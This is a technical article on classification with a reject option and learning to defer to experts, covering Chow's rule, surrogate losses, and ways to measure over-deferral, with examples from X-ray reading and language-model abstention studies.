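# Learning with rejection and the problem of deferring more samples than necessary

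## The option to reject, and how much rejection is optimal

Learning with rejection is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, however doubtful the case. A classifier with a reject option has two parts: a predictor, which outputs a class, and a rejector, which decides for each input whether to use that output. Declining carries a penalty because a person or a slower system must then handle the input. In the simplest version of the problem, rejection proper, this penalty is a fixed number. In learning to defer, the input goes to a particular expert, human or machine, who charges a fee and may also be wrong. Either kind of system can decline too often, seeking help on inputs where the benefit is smaller than the penalty. This fault is called over-deferral, and recognising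 it requires knowing how much declining would have been right.

A hospital might use a model to read chest X-rays for pneumonia. The model is nearly certain about most images, but it gives one with a faint shadow a 60% chance of pneumonia. The hospital can act on that answer and accept a 40% chance of a mistake, or it can send the image to a radiologist, which takes up the radiologist's time and keeps the patient waiting. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) gives the similar example of tumour diagnosis, and *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) describes an automatic telephone system that passes a caller on to a human representative.

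*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons a model can be in doubt, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the classes overlap, for example if two patients have indistinguishable images but only one is ill, or when the model is too simple to follow the real boundary between the classes. More training data fixes neither problem. An input is novel when it resembles nothing in the training data, such as an image from an unfamiliar scanner. The classical theory of rejection concerns ambiguity. It starts from the probability of each class given the input, which nobody can estimate reliably for a truly novel input.

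### The rejection loss and Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer 0, and a rejection $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its true class and $h(x)$ for the predictor's answer. The loss on one input is then

$$
\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases} c & \text{if the rejector declines } x,\\ 1 & \text{if the predictor answers and } h(x)\neq y,\\ 0 & \text{if the predictor answers and } h(x)=y.\end{cases}
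$$

In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) call this the zero-one-c loss. Its average over all inputs is the system loss, which equals the share of inputs the predictor gets wrong plus $c$ times the share the rejector declines. Coverage is the share of inputs the predictor answers.

Suppose for the moment that someone knows the true probability of every class given $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the highest of them. If the predictor answers, it does best to name the most probable class, and it will be wrong with probability $1-p(x)$. Answering therefore has an expected cost of $1-p(x)$. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the true class turns out to be. Rejection is the cheaper option when $c < 1-p(x)$, that is, when

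$$
p(x) < 1-c .
$$

At equality, the two options have the same expected loss, so either will do. No other rule can have a lower system loss, because this one takes the option with the lower expected loss on every input. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, an engineer who published two papers on the subject, in 1957 and 1970. Ashok Agrawala reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

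The cost $c$ is a ratio, which makes it easier to set than it looks. If $W_e$, $W_r$ and $W_c$ are the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct answer in any unit, Chow showed that the threshold depends only on

$$
c=\frac{W_r-W_c}{W_e-W_c}.
$$

If a misread X-ray costs a hospital 2,000 euros, a radiologist's reading costs 200 and a correct automatic reading costs nothing, then $c = 0.1$ and the model should answer when its top probability is at least 0.9. Bartlett and Wegkamp insist that the cost be set beforehand. In medicine, they would base it on the price of further tests and perhaps of delayed treatment. They also note that $c$ can be read as the largest chance of error the user will tolerate on any one input. The share of errors among the inputs the model answers therefore cannot exceed $c$.

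Very low and very high values of $c$ make the problem trivial. At $c=0$ the system can reject everything without penalty. With two classes and $c$ at one half or more, rejection has no advantage because a random guess has an expected loss of one half, as Cortes and colleagues note. With $n$ classes the top probability is never below $1/n$, so an optimal system stops rejecting once $c$ exceeds $1-1/n$. Most of the literature assumes $c<1/2$.

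The rule also requires less knowledge than the derivation suggests. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that with $c=0.2$, it makes no difference whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because the system answers in both cases. The decision depends only on which side of 0.8 the probability lies, so an error in estimating it does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side.

### What one more rejection buys

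In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) Chow worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Lower the rejection cost slightly, from $c$ to $c-\Delta$, and the rejector will decline some inputs that it used to let through. Each of these has an error probability of at most $c$, or the rejector would have declined it before, and of at least $c-\Delta$, or the rejector would not decline it now. Each new rejection therefore removes about $c$ errors. With $E$ for the error rate and $R$ for the rejection rate, both as shares of all inputs,

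$$
\frac{dE}{dR}=-c .
$$

At $c=0.1$, the last ten rejections remove one error, and the predictor would have been right on the other nine inputs. This is acceptable because ten rejections at 0.1 add the same loss as one error. Rejecting beyond this point adds more loss than it removes, and the tradeoff keeps getting worse as more inputs are rejected. On a two-class problem, even the first rejections prevent at most half an error each. Chow expected practitioners to recognise this pattern, writing that "excessive rejection is generally required to reduce residual errors".

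In one of Chow's examples, two classes are equally common and overlap on three eighths of all inputs. In the overlap, the likelier class has a probability of 2/3, and everywhere else the class is certain. A predictor that has to answer everything will be wrong on one eighth of the inputs. Rejecting the whole overlap removes all of those errors, at three rejections per error, and so reduces the expected loss by 0.125. If $c$ is 0.2, the rejections add back only 0.075, so rejecting is worthwhile. If $c$ is 0.4, they add back 0.15, and the system is worse than one with no reject option even though it never gives a wrong answer.

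The optimal rejection rate depends on the problem, as a second example of Chow's shows. The input is a single measurement, normally distributed with the same spread in each of two equally common classes, and the optimal rejector declines a band around the midpoint between the two means. By Chow's formulas, when the means are two standard deviations apart, a predictor that must answer every input errs on 15.9% of them. At $c=0.1$ the optimal rejector declines 52% of inputs, which lowers the error rate to 1.8% and the system loss from 0.159 to 0.070. At $c=0.2$ it declines 33%. If the means are four standard deviations apart and $c=0.1$, it declines only 7%. So a system that declines half its inputs may be optimal, even though a tenth may be too many on an easier problem.

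These calculations assume that the true probabilities are known. Chow suggested that one could compute a system's error rate from its rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tried this in 1972, in a note that Agrawala also included in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. When they estimated the parameters of the bell curves from data instead of assuming them known, the method underestimated the error rate.

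### When the input goes to an expert who can be wrong

A fixed penalty is a reasonable way to model rejection when nobody knows, or needs to know, what happens to the input afterwards, but often somebody does know. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) consider a melanoma detector that is inaccurate on non-pigmented melanoma and has learned to give low confidence in those cases. Chow's rule would pass them to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, the doctor may diagnose some illnesses so well that the model should pass them on even when it is fairly confident. They concluded that one should train the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, including the expert's.

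The loss changes in one place. Let $m$ be the expert's answer and $c_0$ the fee for consulting the expert. If the system defers, it pays

$$
c_0+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y],
$$

where the second term is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the predictor answers, the loss is the same as before. The fee can stand for quite different things: Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, mention the money that a human expert costs and the computation that a larger model needs.

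The derivation runs as it did for Chow's rule. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right on input $x$. Answering has an expected cost of $1-p(x)$, and deferring has an expected cost of $c_0+1-q(x)$. Deferring is at least as cheap when

$$
q(x)-p(x)\;\geq\; c_0 .
$$

The system should defer an input only when the expert's accuracy on it exceeds the predictor's by at least the fee. The predictor's confidence alone is no longer enough to make this decision, but many deployed systems still rely on it alone. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues describe this practice in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, which studies cascades, chains of models that pass each input along until one model is confident enough. The usual stopping rule does not account for the errors that the next model will make.

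If the expert is equally accurate on every input, so that $q(x)=q$, the new rule collapses into Chow's with

$$
c=c_0+(1-q).
$$

Madras and colleagues proved the corresponding equivalence for their training objectives, and Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, likewise treats rejection as deferral to a single expert of constant cost. The rejection cost $c$ is easy to confuse with the fee $c_0$, but $c$ also includes the expected cost of the expert's mistakes. Suppose an expert charges 0.05 and is right 92% of the time. The system should reject inputs whose top probability is below 0.87, but if the designer enters the fee as the rejection cost, it will reject everything below 0.95. Even a perfectly trained model will then defer too often. On an input at 0.90, for example, it will defer at an expected cost of 0.13 when predicting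 would have an expected cost of 0.10.

### Three inputs

Suppose the X-ray model assigns three images top probabilities of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.60, and these probabilities are correct. The table gives the expected cost of each option, first with a fixed rejection cost of 0.1 and then with a radiologist who is right 92% of the time and charges a fee of 0.05. Deferring to that radiologist costs 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13.

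| Top probability | Cost of answering | Cost of rejecting, and best choice | Cost of deferring, and best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.10, answer | 0.13, answer |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10, reject | 0.13, defer |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10, reject | 0.13, defer |

In both settings, the model answers the first image and rejects or defers the other two, so its coverage is one third. With the fixed rejection cost, the average expected loss is 0.077, compared with 0.193 if the model answered all three images and 0.100 if it rejected all three. With the radiologist, the best policy has an average expected loss of 0.097, compared with 0.193 for answering everything and 0.130 for deferring everything.

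Nearly all of the gain from the radiologist comes from the third image, where deferring reduces the expected loss by 0.27, compared with 0.02 on the second. If the fee rises from 0.05 to 0.08, it exceeds the radiologist's advantage of 0.07 on the second image, and the model should keep that image. The decision to defer the third image assumes that the radiologist is as good on faint shadows as on everything else. If the radiologist is right on only 62% of such images, then at the original fee the expected loss is 0.43 for deferring and 0.40 for answering, so the model should answer even though this is the image on which it is least sure.

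### Why training needs a substitute for the loss

The designer doesn't know the true probabilities and has only a set of examples with known classes and, for deferral, a record of the expert's answers to them. The designer can look for the predictor and rejector with the lowest average loss on these examples, but this average is hard to minimise. A small change to the model's parameters leaves it unchanged unless some example crosses from right to wrong or from answered to rejected, when it jumps. Modern training methods follow the slope of the loss downhill, and here the slope is zero almost everywhere. Exhaustive search is impractical too. Cortes and colleagues describe the minimisation as computationally hard for most families of functions.

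Designers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that has a useful slope and whose minimum, if they have chosen well, lies in the same place. Bartlett and Wegkamp built one for two classes, −1 and +1, and it is simple enough to follow all the way through. Their model outputs a single score $f(x)$. The sign of the score is the predicted class, and the system rejects when the score is close to zero. Let $z=y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the sign is right. The surrogate is

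$$
\phi(z)=\begin{cases}1-az & \text{if } z<0,\\ 1-z & \text{if } 0\le z<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } z\ge 1,\end{cases}\qquad a=\frac{1-c}{c}.
$$

At $c=0.1$ the slope $a$ is 9, so the penalty grows nine times as fast on the wrong side of zero as it shrinks on the right side. For an input that belongs to class +1 with probability $\eta$, raising the score from 0 towards 1 lowers the expected penalty by $\eta$ per unit when the class is +1 and raises it by $9(1-\eta)$ per unit when the class is −1. The net change is $9-10\eta$ per unit, which is negative only if $\eta$ is above 0.9. The score with the lowest expected penalty is therefore 1 when $\eta$ exceeds 0.9 and, by the same reasoning, −1 when $\eta$ is below 0.1. In between, the best score is 0, and the system rejects. This is Chow's rule at $c=0.1$, and training arrives at it without estimating a probability.

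A surrogate with this property is Bayes-consistent, which means that minimising its expected value over all possible functions also minimises the system loss. Bartlett and Wegkamp also proved a stronger result that covers scores that are only close to the best. If the system rejects whenever the score is between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, the system loss exceeds its optimum by at most $2c$ times the amount by which the surrogate exceeds its own minimum. At $c=0.1$, a model within 0.05 of the best surrogate value is within 0.01 of the best system loss.

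Bayes-consistency is a safeguard, since a surrogate without it can steer training towards the wrong rejections however much data there is. But the guarantee has two conditions, and no actual system meets either. "Expected value" means an average over the whole population, which amounts to unlimited data. "All possible functions" means that the model can set its score on each input independently of the others. Neither a linear model nor a neural network of a given size can do this. Such a model has to accept worse scores on some inputs to get better ones on others, and an exchange that lowers the surrogate need not lower the system loss. Consistency also doesn't determine how much data is enough. Bartlett and Wegkamp did find that learning can go faster when few inputs have probabilities close to the thresholds $c$ and $1-c$, which makes sense, since a small estimation error flips the decision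 on those inputs.

Cortes and colleagues objected to the standard notion of consistency because it ignores the set of functions from which the model comes. Mao recounts a 2023 result by Hussein Mozannar, Hunter Lang and colleagues about two Bayes-consistent losses for deferral. Minimising either loss over the available functions may fail to find a predictor and rejector that together make no mistakes, even when those functions include such a pair.

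### From cheque readers to two rival designs

Chow derived his rule in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation, for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. His design had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for data too ambiguous to read. He assumed the statistics of the printing noise were known, both then and in his 1970 paper, written at IBM. In 2008 Bartlett and Wegkamp considered systems that must learn from examples, and proposed a loss that a computer can minimise efficiently. Their rejector was still a threshold on the predictor's own score. In 2016 Cortes and colleagues made the rejector a separate function and trained it together with the predictor. Madras and colleagues then added the expert and introduced the name "learning to defer".

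Cortes and colleagues choose the predictor $h$ and the rejector $r$ from different families of functions, and the system rejects whenever $r(x)\le 0$. They separate the two because a threshold on the predictor's score is enough when the predictor is the ideal one, but may be unable to express the right rejections when the predictor comes from a limited family. In their example, the inputs lie on a line, the predictor splits the line at a single point, and the inputs to reject are all those to the left of some other point. A threshold on the predictor's score can only reject a band centred on the split, while a separate rejector of the same simple kind can reject exactly the right inputs. This approach requires training a second function, with a surrogate loss that must work for both functions at once.

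Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead made deferral an extra class. A network for ten classes gets eleven outputs, and the system defers when the eleventh has the highest score. This fits easily into existing training code, which probably explains much of its appeal. Cortes and colleagues had considered a similar approach but decided against it because rejection is not a class, as no X-ray has the true label "reject". Mozannar and Sontag avoided this problem by using cost-sensitive learning, which assigns a cost to every possible output on each example and doesn't require any output to be the true label. From this they derived a Bayes-consistent surrogate that generalises cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

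With unlimited data and unrestricted functions, a Bayes-consistent loss leads to the same optimal decisions whether rejection is handled by a separate rejector or an extra class. With a real network and a finite training set, the two designs can fail differently. A separate rejector can draw its boundary in the wrong place even when the predictor is sound. An extra class is scored against the ordinary classes in a single model, so anything that raises its score in training also affects how well the model learns to classify.

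## How to tell that a system defers too much

A system defers too much when it sends the expert inputs where the benefit of the expert's help is too small to justify using it. The deferral rate alone can't reveal this, because a high rate may be justified, as Chow's bell-curve problems showed, and a system with a low rate may still be sending the expert the wrong inputs.

### Splitting the excess loss

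Take the predictor as fixed, however good or bad it is. For each input $x$, let $e(x)$ be the probability that its answer is wrong, and let $k(x)$ be the full price of declining, which is $c$ for rejection and $c_0+1-q(x)$ for deferral. The best rejector for this predictor always takes the cheaper option. Any other rejector loses the difference between $e(x)$ and $k(x)$ wherever it takes the dearer one, and loses nothing elsewhere. If $L$ is its system loss and $L^*_h$ is the loss of the best rejector for the same predictor $h$, then

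$$
L-L^*_h=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(k-e)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{declined and } e<k]\big]}_{\text{over-deferral}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(e-k)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{kept and } e>k]\big]}_{\text{under-deferral}},
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The first term is the cost of declining inputs on which the predictor's expected error was below the price. The second is the cost of keeping inputs on which it was above. Neither term can be negative, so a system can suffer from both faults at once.

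The three X-ray images from the previous section had error probabilities of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.40, and deferring to the radiologist incurred a loss of 0.13. Suppose a rejector defers the first and third images and keeps the second. Its average loss is 0.137, compared with 0.097 for the best rejector. Over-deferral on the first image accounts for 0.033 of the 0.040 difference, and under-deferral on the second accounts for 0.007. Both rejectors defer two of the three images, so comparing their deferral rates would not reveal the over-deferral.

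Nobody can observe $e(x)$ for a single input. A test set shows only whether the predictor's answer was right, and a right answer on a declined input does not make the rejection a mistake. An evaluator therefore has to group inputs, for example by the predictor's confidence, and compare the predictor's error rate in each group with the penalty for declining that group. This tends to understate both terms, since good and bad decisions within a group cancel out.

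The evaluator also needs the predictor's answers on the inputs the system declined. A language model that abstains gives no answer, so in *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the model for its best guess after each abstention.

### The break-even test

Comparing two whole systems takes less information. Let $E$ be a system's total error, meaning the predictor's errors on the inputs it keeps plus the expert's errors on the rest, as a share of all inputs. If the system defers a share $d$, its loss is $E+c_0d$. Moving from system A to system B, which defers a further share $D$, lowers the loss only if

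$$
E_A-E_B>c_0D .
$$

For rejection, $c$ takes the place of $c_0$, and $E$ counts only the errors on inputs the predictor keeps.

Suppose the fee is 0.1 and a new version of a system defers 30% of inputs instead of 10%, which lowers the total error from 8% to 7%. The extra deferrals add 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points to the system loss and the lower error removes 1, so the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.10. Dividing the drop in error by the rise in deferral rate gives the fee at which the two versions tie, 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. If the fee isn't known exactly, it may be enough to know that it is more than 0.05. The test needs only each system's total error and deferral rate, so it also works on published tables, such as those for extra-class and multi-expert systems.

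In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) had a small language model read articles on clinical trials and answer 1,218 questions about whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or did neither. Li then deferred the model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger general-purpose model with no training on the task. The table converts the published accuracies into counts.

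| Questions deferred | Wrong final answers | Errors saved per extra deferral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | |
| 121 | 81 | 0.07 |
| 243 | 101 | −0.16 |
| 365 | 126 | −0.20 |
| 609 | 150 | −0.10 |

The first 121 deferrals save eight errors, so they are worthwhile if the fee is below 0.066. The larger model costs $2.44 in computing time per 1,000 questions, so deferring these questions makes sense if a wrong answer costs more than about four cents. The next 122 deferrals add 20 errors and would be over-deferral even if the larger model were free. Li did not compute a confidence interval for the first 121 deferrals and so claims no improvement from them, and a difference of eight errors is too small to rely on.

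The table also shows why small steps are better than large ones. If the first step had saved 30 errors, deferring 243 questions would still have looked better than deferring none, even though the second half of those deferrals did only harm.

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, identify three cases where one of two rejectors on the same classifier is better at any rejection cost between 0 and 1, so the cost need not be known. If both reject equally many inputs, the one that keeps more correct answers is better. If both let through equally many errors, the one that rejects fewer inputs is better, because the other's additional rejections are all of correct answers. If both keep equally many correct answers, the one that rejects more inputs is better, because its additional rejections are all of errors.

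When an organisation has a limit on consultations instead of a fee for each one, the limit implies a fee. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes this fee as a Lagrange multiplier, the amount per deferral that would keep the deferral rate within the limit.

### Why accuracy on accepted inputs misleads

Many evaluations report how often the predictor is right on the inputs it keeps. This accuracy can rise even when deferring makes the whole system less accurate. In Li's experiment, deferring 243 questions cut the small model's error rate on its remaining answers from 7.3% to 2.6%. But the combined system got 12 more questions wrong than the small model did alone, because the larger model made 76 errors on the deferred questions and the small model would have made 64.

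Accuracy on accepted inputs leaves out the expert's errors, the fees and the correct answers that the system withheld. Condessa and colleagues point out that a rejector that declines every error scores 100%, even if it also declines many correct answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% on which it was most confident.

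Real models come close to these extremes. When Zong and colleagues told Meta's Llama 3 8B to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, the error rate among its answers fell from 68% to 12%, but it answered only one question in 500. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra was right on 54% of the questions it answered, and none of the seven other models exceeded 38%. But Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that had a correct option. That figure doesn't measure over-deferral, because Astra might have answered many of those questions wrongly.

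Heavy abstention can also look worse than it is. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions under their full prompt, and 36% of those answers were wrong. When they stopped asking it to state its confidence, it answered only 25%, with 26% wrong. They call this over-abstention because the model became worse at identifying its likely errors. By the break-even test, however, the change is an improvement at any rejection cost below 0.44, since wrong answers fell from 20% of all questions to 6.5% while abstention rose by 31 points. The prompt's scoring gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which by Chow's formula is a rejection cost of 0.3. At that rejection cost, the version that abstained more had a loss of 0.29, against 0.33 for the full prompt. Even abstaining on every question would have given a loss of only 0.30. The model gets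 about half of these questions wrong when it has to answer, so even poorly targeted abstention reduces the loss.

### Measures that help

An accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on accepted inputs against coverage as the rejection threshold changes. Two rejectors can be compared fairly at the same coverage, but the curve doesn't show which coverage to choose. It can also be hard to produce. Hendrickx and colleagues note that some rejectors have no threshold to adjust, and that a rejector trained jointly with its predictor may need retraining for every point.

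*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) suggests plotting generalised risk, which is the number of errors on accepted inputs as a share of all inputs. The system loss is the height of this curve plus $c$ times the share declined. The paper also recommends the area under the curve as a summary, because the usual area, which is measured under a curve of the error rate among accepted inputs, puts too much weight on confident errors. With 1,000 inputs, an error on the most confident answer adds about eleven times as much to the usual area as an error halfway down the confidence ranking, but only twice as much to the new area. Switching to the new area changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of the paper's six datasets.

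Rejection precision, or abstention precision, is the share of declined inputs that the predictor would have got wrong. With a fixed rejection cost $c$, each rejection counts as $c$ errors and prevents, on average, a number of errors equal to the precision. A system whose precision is below $c$ would therefore do better to answer everything. A system whose precision is above $c$ may still defer too much, because precision is an average and some of the declined inputs may have a chance of error below $c$. Even an optimal rejector can have a precision far below 100%. In Chow's example with 52% of inputs declined, its precision is only 27%.

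Zhang and colleagues measured abstention precision for three open language models on three sets of factual questions. They compared three estimates of confidence, withholding the same share of answers with each, 44% on average. Precision averaged 59.5% when they used the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, and 74.8% when they asked the model whether its answer was true. It reached 84.6% with semantic entropy, which they computed by sampling ten more answers and measuring how much these differed in meaning. So about 40 of every 100 abstentions withheld a correct answer with the weakest estimate, and about 15 with the strongest. But a system with high precision can still abstain too little. Even with semantic entropy, 31% of the remaining answers were wrong, so at a rejection cost of 0.2 these systems should abstain more.

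Precision also depends on how often the system abstains. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, stop a language model partway through a solution when it seems likely to fail. Without abstaining, their two models solve 87% and 88% of school mathematics problems. Abstaining on 90% of the problems raised accuracy on the rest to 99%. By these figures, only 13% to 14% of the abandoned solutions would have been wrong. No rule could have done noticeably better at that abstention rate, because the models get only 12 or 13 of every 100 problems wrong.

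Rejection quality, proposed by Condessa and colleagues, divides the ratio of wrong to right answers among declined inputs by the same ratio among all inputs. Random rejection scores about 1. Li's 243 deferrals contain 64 wrong answers and 179 right ones, against 89 and 1,129 overall, which gives a rejection quality of 4.5. The small model was wrong much more often on the deferred inputs than overall, but deferring them still made the system worse because the larger model did even worse on them. The measure is also a poor guide to how much to reject, since a rejector that declines only one input, on which the predictor was wrong, has infinite rejection quality.

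A third measure from the same paper, classification quality, is the share of inputs on which the system either accepts a correct prediction or rejects an incorrect one. It is highest where the system loss at $c=1/2$ is lowest. Many sensible rejections would therefore count as mistakes for a hospital with a rejection cost of $c=0.1$.

### Right for this predictor, needless for a better one

Suppose the X-ray model is wrong on 30% of images from portable machines, and deferring them costs 0.13. Deferral is plainly right, and saves 0.17 per image. But suppose the same network, better trained on the same data, would be wrong on only 5% of them. That network should keep these images, and next to it the current system wastes 0.08 on each one. If the yardstick is the best rejector for the current predictor, there is no over-deferral here at all. If it is the best attainable pair of predictor and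 rejector, with loss $L_{\text{best}}$, the deferrals are needless. The excess over that pair is

$$
L-L_{\text{best}}=(L-L^*_h)+(L^*_h-L_{\text{best}}).
$$

The first bracket is the part due to the rejector, which splits into over-deferral and under-deferral as before. The second is the part due to a weak predictor, which remains even with the best possible rejector for it. Making the system defer less would correct over-deferral in the first bracket, but on the portable X-rays it would raise the loss, and only a better predictor would help. A practical check is to train the same network as an ordinary classifier and measure its performance on the inputs that the system defers.

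A result from Davidov and colleagues depends on the same distinction. Their rule abandons a solution when its chance of success falls below the value of abstaining. If the system's estimate of that chance is exact, a model using the rule never does worse than the same model without abstention. However, they prove that the rule is the best possible policy only when the underlying model is optimal.

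Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of better answers from the effect of better abstention. They studied TruthRL, which trains a language model both to answer and to abstain by rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones, and scoring abstention in between. At the same coverage, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the original model with a semantic-entropy threshold. Their abstention precision was almost identical, at 84.3% and 84.6% respectively. TruthRL had the lower error rate because training had made the model better at answering the questions, but it was no better than a simple threshold at choosing which ones to decline.

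## A separately trained rejector, and why it can reject the wrong inputs

Cortes and colleagues trained a separate rejector $r$ together with the predictor $h$ because a confidence threshold cannot always select the right inputs to reject. With two classes, −1 and +1, the sign of $h(x)$ is the predicted class, and the system rejects $x$ when $r(x)\le 0$.

Adding numbers to their one-dimensional example shows what it implies for over-deferral. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Below 3 the class is equally likely to be −1 or +1, between 3 and 6 it is always −1, and above 6 it is always +1. The predictor can split the line at only one point, and its confidence is the distance from that point. The best split is at 6. At a rejection cost of 0.1, the system should reject everything below 3, for a loss of 0.03.

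A confidence threshold can reject the inputs below 3 only if it also rejects everything nearer the split. Its lowest possible loss is 0.1, from rejecting every input. If the split can move too, putting it at 3 and rejecting everything within 3 units of it lowers the loss to 0.06, the best this approach can do, but the system still rejects twice as many inputs as it should. A separate rejector that splits the line at 3 achieves the loss of 0.03.

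### Two surrogates for a pair of functions

Cortes and colleagues built their surrogates from a simple observation. When the system accepts a wrong answer, $y\,h(x)$ is at most zero and $r(x)$ is positive, so $y\,h(x)-r(x)$ must be negative. A penalty on negative values of that difference therefore covers every accepted mistake. Adding a penalty for rejection gives two losses, Max Hinge and Plus Hinge:

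$$
L_{\mathrm{MH}}=\max\Big(1+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(r(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\;\; c\,\big(1-\beta r(x)\big),\;\; 0\Big),
$$

$$
L_{\mathrm{PH}}=\max\Big(1+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(r(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\,0\Big)+\max\Big(c\,\big(1-\beta r(x)\big),\,0\Big).
$$

The first term penalizes accepting a wrong answer. It is at least 1 in that case and falls to zero only when $y\,h(x)$ exceeds $r(x)$ by at least $2/\alpha$, so a high $r(x)$ avoids the penalty only if the predictor is right by a wide margin. The second term penalizes rejecting. It equals $c$ at $r(x)=0$, grows as $r(x)$ becomes more negative, and falls to zero at $r(x)=1/\beta$. Max Hinge takes the larger of the two penalties and Plus Hinge adds them. Both losses are convex in $h$ and $r$ together, so with the kernel methods that Cortes and colleagues used, training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

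The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine where the rejector draws its boundary. For Max Hinge, Cortes and colleagues proved that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1/(1-2c)$ lead to the ideal decisions, provided that $h$ and $r$ can be any functions. At $c=0.25$ this makes $\beta=2$. Take an input that belongs to class +1 with probability $\eta$. Only three settings can have the lowest expected penalty:

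- Answering +1, with $h=2.5$ and $r=0.5$, has a penalty of 0 if the class is +1 and 2.5 if it is −1, so the expected penalty is $2.5(1-\eta)$.
- Answering −1, with $h=-2.5$ and $r=0.5$, has an expected penalty of $2.5\,\eta$.
- Rejecting, with $h=0$ and $r=-0.75$, has a penalty of 0.625 whatever the class, which is $2.5\times 0.25$.

Each of these is 2.5 times the true expected loss of the same decision, so the decision that minimizes the expected surrogate loss also minimizes the true expected loss.

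A different $\beta$ would move the boundary. Working through the same minimisation with $\alpha=1$ and any $\beta$ shows that the rejector declines inputs whose probability of error exceeds

$$
\frac{c\beta}{1+2c\beta}.
$$

With $c=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, the cutoff is one sixth. The system would reject an input with a 20% chance of error even though the rejection cost is 0.25, and unlimited data would not correct this. With $\beta=4$, the cutoff is one third, and the system would keep inputs it should reject. Plus Hinge has a cutoff of $c\beta$, so it needs $\beta=1$ to match Chow's rule. With the constant meant for Max Hinge, its cutoff at $c=0.25$ would be one half, and it would never reject an input.

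### Rejection rates with two classes

Cortes and colleagues compared Max Hinge with Bartlett and Wegkamp's surrogate, which rejects by a threshold on the predictor's score. They used seven public datasets and chose each method's settings on separate validation data. The table gives their test results at $c=0.25$ for six of the seven.

| Dataset | Loss, threshold | Loss, separate rejector | Rejected, threshold | Rejected, separate rejector |
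|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 19% | 2% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9% | 5% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 7% | 4% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 88% | 44% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 14% | 17% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 40% | 98% |

On the first four datasets, the separate rejector had a lower loss and rejected fewer inputs. The haberman dataset shows over-deferral by a threshold most clearly. The threshold system rejected 44 percentage points more inputs than the separate rejector and prevented additional errors on about 6% of inputs. Each extra rejection therefore prevented about 0.14 errors but added 0.25 to the loss. The threshold system's total loss was 0.261, higher than the 0.25 it would have had by rejecting every input.

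On the liver data, the separate rejector was the one that rejected too much. It declined 98% of inputs, and each extra rejection prevented 0.23 errors on average, slightly less than the rejection cost. Its loss was therefore slightly higher than the threshold's, though the difference is not statistically significant. A hospital would still find the threshold much more useful because it rejects far fewer inputs, and a slightly higher rejection cost would clearly favour it.

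On the seventh dataset, pima, the separate rejector has a published loss of 0.171 and a rejection rate of 70%. These figures cannot both be right, since the rejections alone would make the loss at least 0.175. Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the baseline's threshold until both methods rejected equally many inputs, and they report more errors for the baseline on every dataset. This comparison is also flawed, because the baseline's error rate on the australian data rises from 8% to 35% when it rejects slightly more inputs, but a stricter threshold on the same predictor can only remove errors. The losses in the table are better evidence, and they are lower for the separate rejector on most of these datasets.

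### What goes wrong with three or more classes

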